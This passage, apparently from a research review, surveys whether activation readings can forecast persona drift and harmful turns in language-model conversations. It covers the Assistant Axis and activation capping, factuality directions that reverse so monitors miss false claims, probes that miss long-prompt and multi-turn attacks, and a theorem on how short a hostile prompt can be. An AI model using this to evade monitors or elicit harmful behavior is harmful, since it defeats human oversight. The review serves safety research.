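They also fitted the accuracy curves with the formula from the persona experiments, adding a penalty for complex graphs. The penalty depends on the number of bits needed to list a graph's edges, which is 24 × 4 = 96 for the grid and 16 × 4 = 64 for the ring. The fitted penalty was positive, as expected if the model needs more evidence to accept the grid. In one condition, though, a related constant reached the limit of its permitted range, which may have distorted the estimate. The grid's transition also came later when more of the prompt was about the ring.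 Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against copying, but a prompt with fewer grid segments also has fewer grid pairs to copy.

To test whether the activations affect the answers, they made 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from each graph, and both prompts ended in the same word. They measured the model's preference as the average score of that word's neighbors on one graph minus the average score of its neighbors on the other. Then they copied the activation at the last position from one prompt into the other. A transfer of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means the model's preference on the receiving prompt changed completely to its preference on the donor prompt. The transfer was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The result at layer 30 is unsurprising because the model has 32 layers and has nearly finished its computation by then.

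After transplants in late layers, the model also favored neighbors whose edges never occurred in the receiving prompt. This could reflect inference from the whole graph, or the transplanted activation could have carried an answer that the model had copied from earlier in the donor prompt, which was 1,400 tokens long and probably contained those edges.

The steering experiment is more convincing. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts and added the difference to 500 new ring prompts. At the greatest strength, this closed 45% of the gap between the two preferences. A random vector of the same length closed 2%, and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Subtracting the real vector moved the preference the other way. The same vector is used for every final word, so it can't simply contain the right neighbors,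 and the model probably represents something about which graph is present. Steering had much less effect on particular edges missing from the prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that structure inference and copying operate in parallel, which also fits Ransome's removals.

### Structure that the model does not use

A model can also represent the graph well and still give poor answers. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of walk to three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B in two formats. In one, the walk was the start of the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the user's message contained the walk and an instruction to reply with the next word.

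The models reliably gave valid neighbors in the first format but struggled in the second, even with 1,500 tokens of context. Yet the energy was about the same in both formats, as was the correlation between distances in the activations and distances on the graph. The small difference between formats favored the one with worse answers. Lepori and colleagues call representations inert when they are present but do not affect the response.

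Their other task follows the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. On the 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, guessing any neighbor seen in the walk gives 33% (31% on a 5 × 5 grid and 52–53% on lines). The two-step rule maps the upper half of the grid onto the lower half, so six examples and the question use 13 of the 16 words, and guessing among the other three is right a third of the time. 40% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models used the grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle.

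Four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models reached maximum accuracy when the prompt described the grid. Telling the models the grid's size helped, but not enough for perfect scores. Written reasoning had mixed effects. Turning it off sometimes raised Flash's accuracy substantially, while limiting it to 128 tokens often lowered Pro's. Current models are much stronger and may not fail in the same way.

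Demonstrations can make a model use structure that it otherwise would not. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 solved problems before the question, each with its own walk and its own assignment of words. Accuracy on the two-step rule improved in nine models from seven families.

In the three Qwen3 models that Matsutani and colleagues studied most closely, adding demonstrations had little effect on the energy or on how accurately a probe could recover the graph. But the graph information moved to different directions in the activations, and probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Removing the graph information also did more damage, relative to removing a random subspace, when the prompt contained demonstrations.

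Location matters because a component's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. If later layers read along a direction r, a component of size g along a direction u contributes g × cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and r. At 90 degrees it contributes nothing, however large g is. Better use of the graph explains only part of the improvement, and Matsutani and colleagues say shortcuts such as eliminating candidates also contribute.

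### From a change in activations to a change in behavior

Park and colleagues found that the energy reaches its minimum before accuracy climbs, so the minimum could serve as a warning when the model only has to continue the walk. It doesn't give the number of tokens at which behavior will change in another format. The energy measures how well the model has encoded the structure, but predicting behavior also requires knowing whether later layers will use it. Experiments by Lepori and colleagues and by Matsutani and colleagues changed how the model used the structure while the encoding stayed nearly constant. A behavioral threshold can therefore depend on the wording of the final request as well as on the amount of material before it. If a model has encoded a structure but doesn't act on it, a much longer prompt may not be the only way to bring the behavior out.

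Other geometric measures have similar limits. Hosseini and colleagues measured how straight a path the activations follow from token to token. For random walks on a 6 × 6 grid, straightness correlated at 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbors across five context lengths. But in prompts that ask for the capitals of countries, the straightness of the answers didn't change as examples were added. Persona prompts also consist of questions and answers, so a measure that works on random walks may not work on them.

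Measurements made before the prompt grows may be more useful for forecasting. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026), eight models learned to sort sentences into two classes defined by a direction in each model's own activations. Accuracy rose quickly with examples when the sentences varied a lot along that direction, but stayed low even after hundreds of examples when they varied little. Someone could therefore use the activations for the sentences alone to predict which rules a model will learn easily, though not how many examples it will need.

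In these sorting tasks, the last layer's activations changed gradually, and accuracy was higher where the two classes were easier to separate (a correlation of 0.83). But the last layer directly precedes the output, so this correlation gives little advance warning of a change in behavior.

A direct test for personas would combine two existing methods. An experimenter could track Yan and colleagues' mixture of persona vectors alongside the model's answers as the number of statements grows. They would run the test once with the statements presented as the model's own earlier replies and once with them as text quoted by the user. If the mixture shifted at the same length in both formats but the answers changed in only one, the persona would be present in the other format without affecting the answers. Researchers then could not use the persona's appearance in the activations to determine when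 behavior changes.

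## Reading activations for early signs of a shift in conversation

In the experiments on word grids and personas, the experimenters wrote the whole prompt, but in a conversation the user adds to it at every turn, so the timing of a prediction matters. Suppose someone has confided in a chatbot for ten turns, and its next answer will encourage them to cut off their family. Predicting this from the text alone, without running the model, is a forecast. If a developer can predict it from the activations while the model is processing the latest message or writing the first words of its answer, the developer has a warning and can still stop it. Recognizing the harm in the finished answer is detection, which is too late to stop that answer but may serve as a warning about the next one.

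### Building the Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is a direction in activation space that measures how close a model is to its default assistant persona. Lu and colleagues built one for each of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asks how it views people who take credit for others' work.
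3. Another language model judged how fully each answer played the role, and the experimenters dropped the answers that didn't.
4. They averaged the activations in a middle layer over all tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for the role.
5. They computed the same average for the model's ordinary answers and subtracted the mean of the vectors for fully played roles. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

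The reading for an answer is the projection of its average activations onto this axis. A high reading means the model is close to its usual assistant character.

In a separate analysis, Lu and colleagues looked for the direction in which the role vectors differ most. The default assistant lay near one end of it, and the Assistant Axis pointed largely the same way (cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model). But the main directions of the role vectors account for only 19–34% of the variance in activations during ordinary chats, so a reading on the axis leaves out most of that variance.

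Moving the activations along the axis changes behavior, much as Bigelow and colleagues' steering changes a persona's prior. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the effect also appears in other languages. Across nine languages, steering toward the assistant cut the rate of harmful assistance from 51% to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. Steering away along an axis extracted in the language of the conversation produced a rate only 2.1 percentage points higher than steering away along the English axis.

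### Fifteen turns with a simulated user

Lu and colleagues had three frontier models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics and took a reading for every answer. In coding and writing, the readings stayed within the assistant's normal range. They fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

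Next, they tested how well the user's latest message predicts where the activations for the following answer fall on the axis. They converted 15,000 messages into vectors with a small separate model and fitted a regression. The message explained 53–77% of the variance in position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in the change in position from the previous answer.

These results are compatible. Suppose a tearful message always brings the reading to 2. The change is −6 if the previous reading was 8 and zero if it was 2, so the message determines the position but not the change. Now suppose messages explain 65% of the variance in position, the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55, and nothing else carries over between turns. Messages would then explain roughly 10% of the variance in the change.

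The readings may therefore fall mainly because users write more emotional or probing messages as a conversation goes on. Lu and colleagues caution that each message also depends on the conversation before it. One of their case studies suggests that the effect of old messages can fade. Qwen, told to play a broker of insider information, moved far from the assistant's end and then returned as the user asked for ordinary explanations. By the end, it refused in half of the trials to help with a fake passport, although it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests. In the formula for persona prompts, by contrast, an example keeps its full weight no matter how much text follows it.

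The regression uses only the text of a message, so a developer could fairly easily estimate where the next answer will fall without running the model. Later turns are hard to forecast because estimating the reading at turn 15 from the first five turns would require predicting what the user will write.

The stability in coding may also depend on what experimenters measure. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answer kept to the usual assistant style. After one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after meaningless filler of the same length. The drop often appeared at the earliest point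 measured and didn't grow steadily as the session got longer.

Both results can be right, because Lu and colleagues took their readings while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, which suggests that the model responds to this kind of text in general. Naming a favorite language is harmless, so the drop alone doesn't predict harm.

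### Angels and demons

Low readings can warn of harmful answers a turn in advance. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 different harmful requests. When the reading for the first answer was lower, a larger share of the second answers tended to be harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models.

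A correlation of this size allows only a rough ranking of opening turns by risk. It accounts for 15–27% of the variance in the harm rate, and predicting the rate from the reading reduces the typical error by 8–15% compared with always guessing the average. Each rate is also an average over 440 requests, so the correlation applies to an opening turn's overall risk. Predicting whether one particular answer will be harmful is harder.

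The roles of angel and demon show why the ranking isn't better. Both are about equally far from the assistant, so they have similar readings, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis measures only distance from the assistant, not what the model has become instead. Answers with readings near the assistant's end very rarely led to harm, so a high reading is fairly reassuring. A low reading is a reason to look more closely, which here could just mean reading the prompt, since the words "angel" and "demon" distinguish the two cases.

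Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the shift without predicting it, by a method they call activation capping. If h is the activation vector, v the axis (scaled to length one) and τ a minimum reading, then

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

With a minimum of τ = 5, capping raises a reading of 3 to 5 and leaves a reading of 7 unchanged. Applied to a range of middle-to-late layers, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum using the same attacks and tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new attacks. The unmodified models gave harmful answers to 65–89% of the attacks, so even a 60% cut leaves many successful attacks. These results are good evidence that the axis influences behavior, but capping doesn't show a developer which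 conversations would have gone wrong.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A monitor that reads a fixed direction needs that direction to keep its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show that this can fail. They asked models yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They inserted "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's answer and recorded the activations at that word. A regression then found a direction that gives factual answers high scores and false ones low scores. Their summary measure is

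margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer).

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the false answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, the question adds −2, and the false answer now scores as more factual along the direction.

A short prompt caused such a reversal. In it, the user declared an "opposite day", and two sample questions received wrong answers. The margin for other factual questions and a similar margin for ethical questions both became negative. Perhaps the direction had only ever tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. To reduce this problem, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the factuality direction on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to work in both cases.

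They then used this more robust direction on two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The experimenters replayed both conversations to the main model, Gemma 3 27B, as if it had written them, although it had not. The margin turned negative for questions about the topic of each conversation but stayed roughly the same for general facts. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness produced a similar reversal. The model's accuracy followed the same pattern across the two kinds of question.

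| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

A monitor tested on general facts would therefore seem to work while misclassifying the claims whose representations had changed. An alarm for statements the model represents as false would not go off when the model called itself a god.

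The direction of the effect can switch quickly. When Gemma played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores moved back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, one exchange in which the model criticized its earlier answers restored part of the margin but weakened the margin for general facts. Stories had much less influence. A story about a civilization inside the sun changed almost nothing, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that representations adapt to the role the model is playing. Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast in behavior between harmful advice given as the assistant's own answers and the same advice in documents.

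The reversal also depended on model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the experimenters could not test it on the longer conversations.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma with a direction taken from the position just before the answer. In an empty context, this made the model more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely, while after the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely. A steering constant measured in short prompts could therefore have the wrong sign in a long conversation, and the formula for the transition point would then predict a change in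 the wrong direction.

### How far the objection reaches

The experiments cover only a few conversations and concepts. They also record factuality after the answer has appeared, so they can't show whether the reversal comes early enough to serve as a warning or whether it causes the change in behavior.

Some of the reversals may be regular enough for a monitor to use. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) interprets the factuality direction as tracking what the current character would call true. It cites similar work by Gilg and colleagues on a preference direction. In the default assistant, the preference direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it responds strongly to phishing. If this interpretation is right, a monitor has to identify the character before reading these directions, and the Assistant Axis could help with that.

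It is also uncertain whether the Assistant Axis reverses, because Lampinen and colleagues didn't test it. Lu and colleagues built the axis from answers to single questions, but capping along it made answers safer late in several of their long conversations, including one in which Llama had endorsed a user's suicidal wishes. This suggests that the axis kept its effect in those conversations, although a few case studies can't show that it always does.

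Sturgeon and colleagues found far more stable readings for truth. A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as a historical character in every trial, but the truth probe's readings changed little. They placed the test statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers. This probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because scoring the statements in the model's turn gave similar results. The disagreement might instead come from the different models or topics, or from using an instruction rather than a conversation that had already gone a certain way. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), though, a single harmless instruction to adopt a viewpoint reorganized many representations at once.

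### Long prompts and many turns

Probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to personas, such as the length of the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose attack tokens score 10, all others score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. A 200-token attack in a 1,000-token prompt gives an average of 1.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same attack gives an average of about −1, and the probe misses it.

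Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long harmless text then has more chances to contain a high score. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues average the scores within ten-token windows and take the highest average. The table compares several probes with a Gemini model that reads the text. The harmless multi-turn conversations are about security and are meant to resemble attacks.

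| Method | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, multi-turn | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
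| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The ten-token windows largely solve the problem of length without the 22-fold increase in training cost that came with long examples, but they don't solve the problem of multi-turn attacks. The chosen probe still missed 26% of these, even though the training data for all the probes included them. These probes detect harmful requests, not changes in the model, but dilution affects any reading averaged over a long text. The Assistant Axis is less affected because Lu and colleagues average over one answer at a time.

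Probes for a different property became unreliable in most of the models tested when they were moved from single questions to multi-turn dialogues. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize questions that lack the information needed to answer them. On single questions, the probes' average AUROC was at least 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to rank the cases backwards. The researchers then applied the probes to dialogues in which users revealed the details of a task one turn at a time. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the AUROC fell to between 0.20 and 0.55.

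Probes trained on the dialogues themselves reached about 0.93, but a simple classifier based on the words in the user's messages reached 0.91. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only dialogues at the same turn, the two did about equally well, so the information in the activations was also available in the text.

### Alarms based on the model's answers

Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, so a monitor may have to rely on the model's written output. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested such monitors on 100-turn dialogues. The models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) tracked things like a budget or a warehouse and answered one question per turn. With the whole conversation in the prompt, they answered roughly 60% of the first five questions correctly but about 10% of those after turn 20, even when the questions did not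 get harder.

The answers gave little sign of this. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 over the dialogue, while stability, which measures how similar repeated answers are, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Coherence, which is high when successive steps don't contradict each other, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has adopted a wrong running total can reason from it consistently, so its answers may look more stable as they become less accurate.

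Şenol counted a signal as an early warning only if it set off an alarm before an accuracy monitor did, kept false alarms under control, and did both across models. No signal met all these conditions. Detection was difficult partly because accuracy began falling at the first turn, before a detector could learn what normal looked like. Şenol removed most of the decline by replacing the transcript with a verified summary of the current state, then made the questions harder at planned points. A later version of the coherence alarm flagged 5, 5 and 8 of 18 such dialogues for the three models. It went off before the accuracy alarm in only 4 of the 14 dialogues where both went off.

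A single conversation also contains little evidence. Let p be the accuracy before a drop and q the accuracy after it, and suppose the monitor averages W turns in each of m conversations. To notice the drop 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the drop must be at least

[1.645 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(q(1 − q))] / √(mW).

With p = 0.8 and W = 20, the smallest detectable drop is about 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 points for six pooled conversations and 5 points for 18. Checking at every turn raises these minimums. Pooling can reveal a problem with a product, but it can't show which user's conversation is about to go wrong. The formula applies to right-or-wrong outcomes. Şenol measured accuracy rather than persona and did not test activations, which might carry more evidence per turn.

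### Activations compared with the text

A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain facts about the conversation that the text lacks. They can show how this particular model represents the text, and a monitor can read them with little extra computation while the model runs. A fair test of an activation signal therefore compares it with a good reader of the same text and with the model's own output probabilities.

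In such comparisons, activations have a modest advantage before the answer begins. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted whether shortcuts in physics problems would affect a model, with an AUROC of 0.76. Predictors based on text or behavior scored between 0.48 and 0.67. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty scored 0.73, and 135 groups of problems were too few to distinguish this from the probe's score. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene beat a text classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned, and by much more afterwards. The classifier read only the prompt, so part of the later advantage may come from information in the written reasoning.

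While a model is answering, monitoring its activations can be faster than monitoring its text. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads activations for signs that harmful text is about to begin. On a set of harmful advice, it reached an AUROC of 0.86 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.82 for a guard model that reads the text as it appears. The monitor added 2% to the response time, compared with 79% for the guard. Both AUROC figures use the score at the end of the answer, so they measure detection rather than early warning. In separate tests on openly harmful requests, the monitor went off within the first 64 tokens for 47–74% of prompts, with a threshold set to allow at most 10% false alarms on other data. But a filter could have caught many of those requests before the model started to answer.

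The two kinds of monitor also work well together. When Kramár and colleagues used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimated error was lower than with either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. These estimates were highly uncertain.

How a developer responds to an alarm also matters. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared ways of reminding a model of its persona during simulated conversations. Timing a fixed reminder by measurements of the model's behavior worked no better than repeating it on a schedule. Reminders that addressed the specific behavior that had changed were associated with the largest reduction in drift, but the persona still weakened under every method.

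## Mathematical limits on what a context can do

A bound covers every context in a stated class, such as all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, so a single exception refutes it, whereas a forecast can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The formula by Letey and colleagues gives the expected error over random prompts. It is not a bound, because it doesn't limit the error on any particular prompt.

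A true bound can still be vacuous, excluding nothing of practical interest. Most transformers rescale their final vector before scoring the possible next tokens, which keeps the scores within a fixed range. Suppose the range is −30 to 30 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Then no prompt can give a token a probability above 1 / (1 + 49,999 × e^(−60)), which is below 100% by less than one part in 10^21.

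### A long enough prompt can bring out a rare behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about what safety training cannot achieve. They write the probability that a model gives to any text as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ produces badly behaved text and P₊ well-behaved text. The weight α is the share of P₋ before there is any prompt. After a prompt s, Bayes' rule changes that share to

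1 / (1 + [(1 − α)/α] × [P₊(s)/P₋(s)]).

If α is one in a million, the log-odds of the bad component, P₋, start at −13.8, so the prompt has to supply 13.8 nats of evidence to make the two components equally likely. At 0.1 nats per token, that takes 138 tokens, and another 46 raise the probability of P₋ to 99%. Making P₋ a thousand times rarer would add only 69 tokens.

The theorem assumes that each sentence has a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). It has three conditions:

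- α is greater than zero.
- In text generated by P₋, each new sentence favors P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average, however long the text already is.
- The average score of P₋'s next sentence is at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt.

Then for any positive ε, however small, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The required length, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

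The proof draws its prompts from P₋. On average, n sentences from P₋ supply more than βn nats, so at least one set of n sentences must supply that much. If α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough.

Some common defenses only make the required prompt longer. If the developer samples n answers and shows the best one, the required length increases by (log n)/β, or 1.4 sentences when n is 1,000. Under some further assumptions, a system prompt that encourages good behavior increases the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more in total.

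### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

According to the abstract, the result covers, within the framework, any behavior with a finite probability. Two imaginary models show why the other two conditions also matter. Without a prompt, each writes a harmful sentence one time in a million. In the first model, harmful sentences are independent accidents with the same probability after any text, so no prompt can make them more likely, and ten in a row have a probability of 10^(−60). The second model is a mixture whose bad component writes only harmful sentences, so ten in a row have a probability of about 10^(−6). The theorem applies only to the second model.

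Real language models are at least partly like the second, since examples of a persona make further answers in that persona more likely. Whether β stays constant is less clear. In the fits by Bigelow and colleagues, later examples count for less. If the nth token supplied only 0.1 × n^(−0.3) nats, reaching 13.8 nats would take about 690 tokens instead of 138. Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem can still hold under a power-law decline of this kind, with a different formula for the required length. It would fail if the total evidence leveled off before reaching the required amount.

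They estimated the constants for Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the bad side of a trait such as agreeableness and used it as a stand-in. The stand-in assigned its own text a log-probability about 20 nats per sentence higher than the original did. They also measured how quickly the original came to resemble the stand-in as the prompt grew, and from this estimated (1/β) log 1/α at about three sentences. A few sentences from the stand-in were enough to make the original give bad answers, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

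These estimates of the constants are rough. Across two traits, log 1/α was between 18 and 30. With a length of three sentences, this implies a β of 6 to 10, at most half the directly measured value of 20. In a base model without safety training, β was about a fifth of its value in the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior, so that each sentence of a hostile prompt has more effect.

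The theorem applies to a production model only if its conditions hold, and nobody has shown that they do. It also doesn't give a safe prompt length. Wolf and colleagues suggest that length limits might serve as guardrails in theory, but note that their lengths are upper bounds and shorter prompts may work. To justify a limit, a developer would need to know the most evidence a single token can supply, not the average. If that maximum were 2 nats, a prompt would need at least seven tokens to supply 13.8 nats.

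### A context rewritten as a change of weights

Another line of work replaces the context with a change to the model's weights. If that change had to be small, the context's effect might be limited too. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider one attention layer followed by an MLP. The MLP begins by multiplying the vector it receives by a weight matrix W. Let a be the vector that attention passes on for a given token when there is no context, let a_C be the vector with the context, and let δ be the difference a_C − a. The MLP gives the same output without the context if its weights change by

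ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

To check this, multiply by a. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², ΔW a is Wδ, so (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = Wa_C. A case with two dimensions looks like this:

```
W = | 1  0 |    a = (2, 0)    a_C = (2, 1)    ΔW = | 0    0 |
    | 0  1 |                                       | 0.5  0 |
```

The new weights turn (2, 0) into (2, 1), as required. ΔW has rank one, so it can only add multiples of (0, 1). It has no effect on inputs perpendicular to a, such as (0, 3). In a full transformer block, the residual stream also carries the vector a past the MLP, so the replacement needs an added bias equal to δ.

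For a single token, the rank-one formula restates the change a context makes without limiting it, because a rank-one change to W can produce any result. For any target vector t, adding the rank-one matrix (t − Wa)aᵀ/‖a‖² to W changes the MLP's first result from Wa to t. The size of ΔW is ‖Wδ‖/‖a‖, so bounding it requires first bounding δ, the effect of the context on attention. In practice, finding δ means running the model with the context.

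The theorem also holds for recurrent networks and for untrained ones, so it can't depend on anything a model has learned. Dherin and colleagues show that each added token acts like a step of gradient descent, the usual method of training, but they acknowledge that any sequence of added changes can be written that way. They find the steps themselves more informative. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the steps shrank toward zero as the context grew, while in a recurrent network they stayed unstable. This suggests that the effect of context can level off, but the evidence comes from a toy task.

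Ordinary attention limits δ for a separate reason. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors copied from earlier positions, so it can't be longer than the longest of them. A context with any number of tokens can therefore change the head's output by at most twice the length of that longest vector. But later layers can amplify the change, and a worst-case limit multiplied through dozens of layers soon becomes too loose to be useful.

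If a single fixed weight change, ΔW, could reproduce a context's effect on every token, that would be a real restriction on what the context can do. Dherin and colleagues fitted one ΔW to as many as 100 queries in a one-layer regression model. As the number of queries grew, its error on new queries approached its error on the fitted ones. The fitted ΔW was only an approximation, and the task was much simpler than language.

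Later papers extend the exact formula to more architectures. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers other token positions and blocks, and leaves models trained on language to future work. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn et al., 2025) covers the designs of Gemma, Llama and mixture-of-experts models. Its tests used Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights and Falcon 7B. With 32-bit arithmetic, a patched model without the prompt chose the same token at every step as the original model with the prompt. At lower precision, agreement for Gemma fell to 87.5%, and a more stable version of the patch restored it to 100%.

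Goldwaser and colleagues had to compute a new patch for every token from the prompt and all the text generated so far. They call their framework a "descriptive lens" and note that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm. The formula is exact for production models with these designs, but it doesn't rule out any behavior in them.

### Proofs built on a known mechanism

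Mechanistic knowledge can produce guarantees for very small models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

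With four positions and 64 possible numbers for each, there are 16.8 million inputs, so a computer can check them all. The experiment was meant to prove a minimum accuracy with much less computation.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention, best version | 2 million | 70.2% |
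| Use a simplified model with a crude error estimate | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof relies on a property of one-layer models without MLPs. If such a model is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on more complicated inputs built from the same numbers. The third proof uses the mechanism directly. Since small numbers get little attention, the proof can group all sufficiently small ones together and assume the worst case within the group. More faithful descriptions of the mechanism gave tighter bounds.

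The last row shows what happens when errors add up. Suppose a description leaves 100 errors of 0.01, each positive or negative. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. Someone who doesn't know how the errors interact has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to compound, and propose settling for guarantees about typical cases.

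Even the good bounds concern average accuracy, so a proved accuracy of 95.3% still allows up to about 790,000 wrong inputs, and an attacker needs only one of them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since obtained non-vacuous bounds for models that do modular addition and other group operations. According to the paper, the main obstacle to doing the same for larger models is that the proofs are hard to write, and people have so far written them by hand.

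A guarantee can also cover only inputs close to a given one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies properties of a model's attention for all small perturbations of one input, for instance that the most attended positions stay the same. This could confirm that a finding about an attention head holds for more than one exact input, but it doesn't cover a conversation that changes topic. None of this work provides a useful bound on a production model's behavior over all its contexts.

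### Outputs that no prompt can reach

Control theory studies which states an operator can steer a system into. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply it to prompts. Part of the text is fixed, the user controls k further tokens, and an output is reachable if some choice of those tokens produces it. Their theorem concerns one attention layer. A desired output vector is unreachable if, at any position of the fixed text,

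‖y⊥‖ > kγ.

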